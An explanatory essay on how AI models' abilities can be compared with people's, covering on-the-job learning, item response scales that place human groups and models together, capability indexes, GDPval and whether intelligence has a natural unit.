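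The number of years also doesn't measure how varied the experience was. Rao made this point about people in general, who often repeat one year's experience twenty times instead of gaining twenty years' worth.

Everything a model learned in training is equivalent to experience from before hiring, which predicts little in people. A model's training differs from a human career in many ways, so the correlations don't carry over directly. But an employer who is told that a model has ten years of experience will probably imagine someone who has already learned how the company works, which a newly installed model has not done.

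### Can a model learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, thinks models are held back mainly by their inability to learn from experience. In an essay on when to expect human-level AI, Patel (2025) described spending more than a hundred hours trying to build tools for his show. He wanted models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. A new human editor might start at the same level, but his editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, while the models did not improve.

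He compared working with a model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and attempts a Charlie Parker piece. However good the instructions become, no student will learn to play this way, because much of the skill comes from blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting.

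Models do learn something within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Some tools carry a summary forward, which helps with programming because most of the relevant information is text. Even there, he found that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

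The replies differed on the cause of the problem and how long it would last. Miessler argued in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that Patel hadn't made full use of the tools. That may be true of some of his transcripts, but better instructions would not make a model remember what happened last month. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that people at work mostly learn by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could learn the same way through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regarded these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that some simple extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems.

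One *AI 2027* author mainly disagreed about timing. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that models could learn on the job by about the end of 2028. Before that, companies could retrain their models on recent work weekly, and eventually daily.

Patel's follow-up essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that extra training would not solve the problem. A biologist had told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agreed, but objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job includes many such small tasks, which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved, while a person picks them up after a few corrections. He expected companies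 to release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but thought that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

One response to the second essay was that a company could make up for slow learning by using many copies of a model. Suppose a person needs a year to learn a job and a model needs a thousand years of experience. Ten thousand copies that do the job and pool what they learn would gather that experience in about five weeks. The group would learn faster than the person, although each copy learns far more slowly.

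Parallel practice could work well for skills that many workplaces share, such as filling in a standard tax form. It doesn't work for learning a particular manager's habits, because only she can correct the drafts, and she can't correct ten thousand a day. The response itself gives winning a war as one example of a skill that can't be practiced in parallel.

As of late 2026, models can partly make up for their lack of experience by reading. Claude Opus 5 completed its accounting tasks perfectly by searching the company's files, although it had never worked there. Models can also keep notes for later sessions. Both methods help with written knowledge, and a model can read a company's files much faster than a new employee can. But notes have the same weakness as the saxophone teacher's instructions, because they contain only what the writer noticed and could put into words. In mid-2026, even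 some people who expected current methods to achieve a lot thought that human-like learning from experience still needed new ideas.

When laboratories call a system an intern, the evidence they publish doesn't settle whether it learns as an intern would. OpenAI reported how often its agents completed separate tasks, not whether an agent does better in its third month because of its experience in the first two. A company could test this by giving one copy of a model six months of company work, then giving that copy and a fresh one the same new tasks. Any difference between their scores would measure what the first copy had learned, and the company could compare it with a human employee's improvement over the same period.

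## Can AI models and groups of people be placed on one scale?

The most rigorous way to compare AI models with people is a statistical method used in school exams. Exam boards often need to compare pupils who sat different papers. They can do this with an item response model, which estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The test takers don't have to be human, so in principle an AI model, a class of thirteen-year-olds and a group of chemists can all be placed on the same scale, and anyone with the test scores can recalculate their positions.

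### How an item response model works

In a common version, the chance P of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 73% for a test taker one unit above the difficulty and 88% for one two units above. A question with a steeper slope separates stronger and weaker test takers more sharply, so with a slope of 2, a lead of one unit already gives 88%.

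The same formula can describe average scores on whole tests if we treat a group as a single test taker. Suppose a group of students takes a school test, Model Y takes a harder test, and Model X takes both.

| | School test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | not taken |
| Model X | 88% | 50% |
| Model Y | not taken | 73% |

Assume that both tests have a slope of 1, and set the school test's difficulty at 0. Turning the formula around gives θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)), which leads to these places on the scale, rounded to whole numbers:

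Students: 0 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1

Model X: 0 + ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 2

Hard test: 2 − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 2

Model Y: 2 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 3

Model Y is two units above the students, although they never took the same test. The scale also predicts that the students would score 27% on the hard test and that Model Y would score 95% on the school test. Anyone can check these predictions by giving the tests, which is a big advantage over a label such as "smart high schooler". That label doesn't predict any particular score, so no test result can clearly contradict it.

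The weak point is that only Model X connects the students to Model Y. If half of the school test consisted of picture puzzles, and Model X were so bad at them that it scored 50% instead of 88%, its ability would be 0. The hard test's difficulty would then also be 0, and Model Y would drop to 1, level with the students, even though neither Model Y's score nor the students' had changed.

### Do questions work the same way for people and machines?

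The calculation assumes that a person and a machine of equal ability have an equal chance of answering each question correctly. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for testing AI with tests made for AI, treats it as necessary for comparing two populations. Suppose a child and an AI model have the same total score, but the child gets 95% of the block-counting questions right and the model gets 20%. A single ability number then predicts neither result well. The child would outscore the model if the test had more block-counting questions and fall behind if it had fewer.

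One partial remedy is to estimate the questions' difficulty from people's answers alone, so that adding more AI models can't change it. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) fits the difficulties to human examinees' answers, sets the examinees' average ability at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and only then scores the AI models. If the examinees' abilities follow a bell curve, an AI model with an ability of 1.5 on such a scale would rank above about 93% of them.

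The questions may still work differently for AI models than for people, but researchers can now check for this. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) proposes comparing an AI model's chance of getting each question right with the chance the human curves predict for a person of a given ability. If the curves predict 90% on one question and 30% on another, but the AI model's chances are 30% and 90%, its ability score is a poor guide to which questions it will get right.

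Such checks need results for individual questions from both people and AI models, which most published comparisons lack. In November 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) still listed a joint scale for people and language models as future research. It also mentioned that related models are not independent test takers. Five versions of GPT-5, for example, are likely to give more similar answers than five unrelated models.

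### Human groups on the Rosetta Stone scale

The most ambitious attempts so far use only average scores on whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, and only about a fifth of the possible scores existed. The paper applies the formula above, replacing a model's chance of answering one question correctly with its average score on a benchmark. It estimates a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

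The number 2.65 means little by itself, because the scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, tried to make such numbers easier to interpret by adding people to the scale. It collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups, and entered each group as if it were an AI model.

| Human group | Estimated capability | Some of the scores behind it |
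|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 35% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 88% on school-level science questions |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | one computer science PhD student's 40% on MATH; 22% by PhD-level scientists on GPQA questions outside their field |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 70% and 81% on GPQA questions in their own field |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, counting problems that any of the teams solved |
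| Top performer | 4.53 | a mathematics olympiad champion's 90% on MATH; the top player's 90% on GeoBench, a geography test |

Claude 3 Opus scored just above the skilled generalist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored level with the domain expert. By this measure, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab expected them to reach the level of top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

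That interval is much too narrow to cover all the uncertainty, because the top performer's place is based on two people's scores on two tests. Most of the groups have only two to four scores each. The lab also entered both people's MATH results as scores on the hardest level alone, though the problems came from all levels. Both people would probably have done worse on the hardest level, in which case their groups belong lower on the scale. One of the committee's two scores measures how often finance experts agreed with each other and isn't a test result.

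The formula can also overstate ability when scores are low. Someone who guesses on a four-option test gets 25% right on average, but Ho and colleagues' curve starts at zero. The skilled generalists' 22% on GPQA therefore counts as evidence of some ability, although guessing would score slightly higher on average.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more than these details. The lab's main result leaves out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning that people find easy. When the lab included them, the average human rose above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert, because the formula bases a test's difficulty mainly on how AI models do on it. The people in the average group had taken many tests that are hard for AI, such as predicting where a ball will roll, while the experts had mostly taken tests that are hard for everyone.

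The lab said its result applied to technical and scientific tests, which is accurate, but readers can easily overlook that limit next to a label like "Average Human". One reader objected that the claims couldn't be true as stated, because average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored lower than the leading models. Both are right, and they disagree mostly about the labels. The lab would have caused less confusion by writing "scores above PhD holders on GPQA" instead of "crossed Domain Experts".

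### Four scales instead of one

Removing the tests on which people do best is a questionable way to compare people with machines. A new version of the scale from the end of August 2026 keeps those tests and gives every test taker four abilities instead of one. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated score for AI models that Epoch AI calculates with the Rosetta Stone method. The expected score is now

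g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score one would get by guessing, the four θs are abilities, the four a's show how much each ability matters for that benchmark, and d is its difficulty. On a four-option test, g is 0.25, so guessing no longer counts as ability. Because the abilities are added together, great strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This isn't always realistic, since a brilliant chemist who can't see the diagram may be unable to answer at all. The developers tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't settle on an answer.

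The new version is Bayesian, meaning it starts from stated assumptions and calculates a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best guess. The developers chose names for the four abilities after seeing which benchmarks grouped together.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | about level with skilled generalists | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
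| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group, with a probability of 85–95% | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and office tasks | reaching skilled generalists | committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and common-sense tests | unknown, because nobody had run these tests on the newest models | none |

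Separate rows are more informative than one number, because a company that wants an AI model to look up facts about chemicals should look at a different row from one that wants it to run a week-long project. On one chemistry test, PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best AI model scored 81%. The model did better largely because the test covers far more of chemistry than one person remembers, so the scores are weak evidence of who would run the better experiment.

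With four abilities, the data no longer determine a single answer. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test taker has about six scores. When the developers ran the calculation without extra assumptions, different runs produced different sets of abilities. They therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models would probably improve on the last. The second assumption could build some progress into the results, so the forecasts mostly use models whose abilities are well determined by the scores.

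Even then, ten runs gave two different answers. Six runs gave the answer in the table above. In the other four, the human groups sit about 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities, and the best AI models are about to pass all of them. These four runs also put the best AI models below the average human in fluid intelligence. Both answers fit the scores equally well, and the six-to-four split doesn't mean that one is 60% likely to be right. So in August 2026, this method couldn't show whether leading AI models were better or worse than an average person at abstract puzzles.

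A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that this model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system finds its way around unfamiliar environments. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The forecast that models would reach the level of domain experts in spring 2027 assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate, and that date now looks too late.

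### Rating the questions

Adding AI models or benchmarks to these indexes can change every score already in them. GPT-5, for example, has a capability score of 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' calculation and 2.81 in the Policy Lab's, a difference equal to more than three months of frontier progress. ADeLe, a framework Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by rating the questions themselves.

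ADeLe has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and several fields of knowledge, with written rules that define levels from 0 to 5 and above. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate school. A language model applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked some of its ratings. An AI model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't require a higher level on another scale. These scales are a much more careful version of the ladder from school to PhD, because they rate what each question requires and treat subjects such as history and physics separately.

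A 2026 analysis of 21 AI models' ADeLe scores included a comparison with real pupils. It used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, and the share of 13- to 14-year-olds who had answered each one correctly. It had no individual pupils' answers, so the analysts constructed a virtual pupil. This "good student" correctly answers every question that at least 20% of pupils got right and gets the others wrong, which corresponds roughly to a pupil at the edge of the top fifth.

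The best AI models surpassed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every scale where a comparison was possible. By 2024 or 2025, they also knew enough for most graduate-level questions. The comparison covered 7 of 10 groups of scales. All of its questions were text, so it couldn't reveal the trouble with pictures that made some models look younger than six on children's tests.

No real pupil behaves like the virtual one, since even a good pupil sometimes misses an easy question and solves a hard one. Answers from a few hundred individual pupils would be much better, because the analysts could calculate each pupil's ability the same way they calculate an AI model's and see how widely the pupils vary.

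ADeLe's levels also don't say how many people can reach them. The original rule of thumb was that each level up makes success ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tried to replace it with measured values, using the relation

p = B⁻ᴸ

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, L is the level and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each step. They estimated B at about 5 for knowledge, 32 for the sheer amount of work a question involves, and close to 1 for comprehension. At level 2, this means that about one person in 26 would succeed on a knowledge question, but only one in 1,000 on a question that is hard because of its length. With B close to 1, a higher level hardly makes success any rarer.

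These figures depend on language models' guesses about people who never took the tests. To test such guesses, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the guesses were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the group's own results. On TIMSS, the guesses were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted results, so by that measure the language models' adjustments made the TIMSS estimates worse.

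Estimating the whole world's results is harder still, because the world includes billions of people unlike anyone in the sample. Romero and colleagues found larger errors for more culturally distant groups, but expect better data and models to help. The analysts who built the virtual student considered extrapolation to the world population too fragile and left it out.

### Adults instead of ages

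Burnell and colleagues propose an easier way to compare AI systems with people, which is to rank them against a sample of adults in ten mental faculties. The adults and the AI systems would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. The tasks would stay secret so that no system could train on them, and outside experts would check both the tasks and the results.

The ranking needs no shared difficulty scale and no assumption about how ability grows with age. Beating 70% of adults at reasoning has a clear meaning even if people and AI models solve the tasks in different ways. The ranking also shows weaknesses in individual faculties, which matter because a system below the median in any one of them would probably struggle with some real work. But the ranking stops being useful at the top. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't change its rank, and in a sample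 of 200 adults the 99th percentile depends on two people.

Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026 and illustrated it with three hypothetical systems. They considered existing tests inadequate, especially for attention, learning, social skills and knowledge of one's own thinking. The framework is a good plan for finding out whether models and people can be placed on one scale, but no one has run the tests yet.

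In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
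| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57% comes from judging which tasks it can do, not from ranking it against a sample of people, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 is halfway from child to adult. A third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 comes from vision and hearing, where the assessed version of GPT-4 had no abilities.

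The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Adding the ten scores lets a high score in mathematics make up for missing memory. Multiplying them and taking the tenth root would give both models zero, because neither can store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. A perfect score would also require mastery of all ten areas, which is more than a typical graduate has.

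As of August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* project site still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of stronger models had come out since. Anyone can apply the definition to a newer model, but different graders may well reach different totals.

### Comparing the work itself

OpenAI's GDPval compares finished pieces of work, so it needs neither a theory of mental abilities nor a shared scale. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and are based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts compare an AI model's document, spreadsheet or design with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

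The models have improved quickly on this test. In December 2025, Arora reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version, scored only 82.3%, so small differences may not mean much. With 220 tasks, chance alone could move a score by about five points in either direction.

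Counting ties as successes makes the result look somewhat better than it is. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40%, so each would score 60% rather than 50%. But 84.9% is well above equality for any plausible number of ties, since experts preferred the professional's work in only 15.1% of cases.

This is strong evidence that AI models can produce good work on clearly specified tasks. It doesn't show that they can do everything a professional with 14 years' experience can, because comparing finished documents mostly leaves out deciding which tasks are worth doing and working out what the client meant. The result is also an average across very different occupations, so employers of nurses or film editors would need the figures for those occupations.

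The human side has since disappeared from OpenAI's announcements. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a variant called GDPval-AA v2, with 1,748 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. These are Elo ratings, which chess players also use. An Elo rating comes from the same kind of S-shaped curve as an item response model, with opponents in place of questions:

1 / (1 + 10^(−254/400)) = 0.81

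By the usual Elo formula, the gap of 254 points means GPT-5.6 Sol should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. The ratings cover only AI models, so we can't use them to calculate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would beat a professional. The September result tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval. Adding professionals' work to the Elo comparisons as another player would restore the human reference point.

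## Is the conversion from ability to years arbitrary?

Even a good joint scale for people and models expresses ability in points, which someone still has to convert into years. Critics can object that a year may not be a fixed amount of ability, that a single age may hide large differences between abilities, and that we may learn much less from a machine's score than from a child's.

### Steady or accelerating?

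Suppose that children's average score on a test depends on their age like this:

score = 20 × log₂(age / 2)

Every doubling of age then adds 20 points. A model takes the test in three successive years.

| Year | Model's score | Age at which children average that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 | 60 | 16 |

The model's score rises by a steady 20 points a year, but its cognitive age rises by four years and then eight, so its progress is accelerating when measured in age. Both descriptions are correct, and testing the model again couldn't show which is better, because they describe the same three results.

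The two scales do lead to different forecasts. After the second year, someone extending the trend in points would predict a score of 60, which corresponds to an age of 16. Someone extending the trend in ages would predict an age of 12, or about 52 points.

The acceleration depends on the children as much as on the model. The average child gains one year of mental age per year by definition, even if scores rise more slowly in later childhood. One could also label each score with the year in which AI first reached it. On that scale, AI would always advance by one year per year, and children would slow down, taking four years for the first step and eight for the second.

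An age scale measures something real, the time children take to reach a given score. Between its second and third tests, the model made the progress that takes an average child eight years. That is true however one spaces the scores, and it is the best defence of converting them into years. The conversion becomes arbitrary when people assume that eight years of growing up adds twice as much ability as four.

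### Does capability have a natural unit?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every measure of AI progress has this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs a vertical axis with an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. But according to Lewis, equal steps in a test score may not be equal steps in the skill it tests, and that skill may be only loosely related to what people care about. Running speed has excellent units, for example, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

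Lewis compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, curves sharply upwards. He thinks they show much the same progress on differently stretched axes, like the points and ages in the example. Treating minutes of time horizon as an amount of capability also has an odd consequence. The time horizon rose by 426 minutes between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719, which would make this one update a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

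The index has no natural unit either. On its S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% on a test counts as the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second gain would be only about two-thirds as large. Lewis cites a comparison in which the curve and the line fitted the scores about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between them. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall trend looks similar either way. He worries more that researchers design new benchmarks around the models available at the time, which can stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

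The distances on such a scale can also clash with people's impressions. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. They suggested that people had got used to the many models released in between, or that the estimates for older models were unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances come from the method's assumptions and needn't match anyone's sense of progress.

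One commenter replied to Lewis that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. If so, the alternatives to human age share its weakness, and anyone who rejects ages for having uneven units should be equally careful about trend lines on an index. Lewis also accepts that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without measuring either. For example, the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similarly, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was clearly larger than a typical minor update.

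### What survives a change of scale?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and results on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They then checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

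Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The best forecasts on these came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models like o1 and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML.

Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours. In plain hours, even the slower trend of the older models would count as acceleration. Compressing the upper part of the scale could instead make the whole curve straight, so that progress looked steady.

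A sudden change in speed is harder to remove by rescaling. If progress abruptly doubles in speed, any smooth rescaling multiplies the speeds just before and after the change by the same factor, so the new speed is still double the old one. A break in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would therefore depend less on the choice of scale than the exact shape of the curve since then. But Epoch can't be sure the change was sudden, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well.

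The break could also come from the scale. If the marks on a ruler get closer together halfway up, a plant that grows steadily will seem to speed up. Lewis suspects that something similar happened in 2024, when researchers released many tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning that suited the new models. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the index may have corrected for the difference.

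The WeirdML result fits his explanation, because a single test has no point where old tests are joined to new ones. It also fits Epoch's explanation that companies hadn't trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch adds that the analysis could have missed a break in the trend, because there was only about a year of earlier WeirdML results.

Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that benchmarks can roughly rank models and show when one first manages a task, but can't show that AI is halfway to superhuman ability. On FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become a much better mathematician or learned one technique that all 60 require.

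For cognitive ages, this means that the claim "the new model outscores the average eight-year-old and last year's didn't" does not depend on the scale. Neither does a comparison of how long a model and a child took to get from one score to another. The claim "the model is maturing faster every year" does depend on the scale, unless it means faster relative to children.

### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

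Lewis allows that someone may eventually find a good unit. Brock went further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (December 2026), arguing that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who wrote in 1997 that the amounts of a quantity must add up, as well as being ordered from less to more. Two one-metre planks laid end to end make two metres, but two people who can each do algebra don't add up to one who can do calculus. Michell complained that psychologists had built instruments to assign numbers without first checking that they were measuring a quantity.

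Brock applies this to Aschenbrenner's school stages and to Sam Altman's claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Both assume equal steps along a single line. He compares such scales to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Topaz, corundum and diamond are each one step apart, but corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

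A ranking can come before a proper measure, as the Mohs scale did. We know that diamond is four times as hard as corundum only because scientists found other ways to measure hardness. Temperature has a similar history. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different scales until theory and better instruments resolved the difference. Brock is right that nobody has found such a measure for intelligence, and until someone does, "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning. But his argument doesn't refute the claim that a model scores like a typical eight-year-old, because that claim requires only an order.

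Money has exact units, and Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI progress because people care about them directly. But these figures don't measure intelligence. Brock points out that a translator whose rates fall because of machine translation hasn't become less intelligent.

### An average that fits nobody

A single age can also hide uneven abilities, even if its units are sound. Suppose Model A has a verbal age of 16 and a spatial age of 5. The average is 10.5, but the model resembles no ten-year-old. A teacher who relied on the average would give it books that are far too easy and puzzles that are far too hard. GPT-5.4's results on Shen and colleagues' version of the Wechsler tests were similarly uneven.

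The average also depends on how much each ability counts. Model B has a verbal age of 11 and a spatial age of 9.

| | Verbal age | Spatial age | Average, equal weights | Average, 60% spatial | Average in points, converted to an age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 5 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Model B | 11 | 9 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

With equal weights, Model A is ahead. If spatial ability counts for 60%, Model B is ahead. Model B takes the lead when the verbal share drops below 4/9, or about 44%, and nothing about the models shows what that share should be.

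The last column converts each age to points with the earlier formula, averages the points with equal weights, and converts the average back to an age. Model B is now ahead, even though the abilities count equally. Changing the scale can reverse a ranking based on the average of several tests, though not a ranking on a single test.

Many benchmarks contain weights that nobody chose for a good reason. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) that the knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If the score is the number of correct answers in these two subjects, a model that is 10 percentage points better at law than another can be 50 points worse at chemistry and still score higher.

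Vaintrob describes a case from late 2025 involving Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. One solved about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest ones, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. Which model was better at math depends on how much the hardest problems count.

The best reply is to report a separate age for each ability. This avoids the average if each ability is reasonably uniform, though vision wasn't on BabyVision. A company choosing between two models still has to weigh their abilities, but it can base the weights on the job. If it needs a model to summarise contracts, it can ignore the spatial age.

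### What would a child's score mean for a machine?

A child's score on one test helps predict their other abilities, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, children who are one standard deviation above average in vocabulary are typically half a standard deviation above average on another test. Abilities also rise together as children grow up.

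For a score to mean the same thing in a child and a machine, the test needs measurement invariance, the assumption behind joint scales for people and models. A mathematics test made up of long word problems lacks it for pupils who are still learning the language, because they will score lower than equally good mathematicians who speak it well. Formally, a test is invariant if

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

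In words, among test takers of equal ability, being a person or a model makes no difference to the chance of each score.

Sühr and colleagues demonstrate a way to check this, using a simple equation for each answer:

answer = α + λ × trait + noise

The loading, λ, measures how strongly the trait influences the answer. One personality test uses people's answers about whether they are inventive as a sign of open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4 it was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. The same answer is therefore much weaker evidence of open-mindedness in GPT-4 than in a person, if the model has such a trait at all.

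Running one model 100 times shows how much its answers vary by chance, but not whether the test can tell different models apart. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) provide better evidence in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk, compared the results with large samples of people, and concluded that the models' apparent profiles came largely from the tests themselves. One likely reason is that models tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models agreed with both statements and their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points on the scale.

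These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability. A personality test has no wrong answers, so a habit of agreeing can look like a trait, but that habit doesn't help solve a block puzzle. For ability tests, the best evidence against invariance is how uneven the models' results are. A psychologist would not have predicted GPT-5.4's trouble with blocks and patterns from its verbal score. Even *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which describes people and models by four abilities, calls a single axis for both "arguably quite objectionable".

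### Models have a general factor too

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor explains why people tend to do similarly well on different mental tests. Brock calls this the serious reply to his own argument. If models have such a factor too, one score might provide a lot of information about them after all.

Models that score well on one standard benchmark tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, well above the figure for people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a share of 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, though some of these were the same model at different settings. Both shares are well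 above the usual range for people. Scores also correlate across subjects. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind.

Part of this reflects the passage of time. Abilities would also correlate very strongly in a group of children aged four to sixteen, because the older ones are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%.

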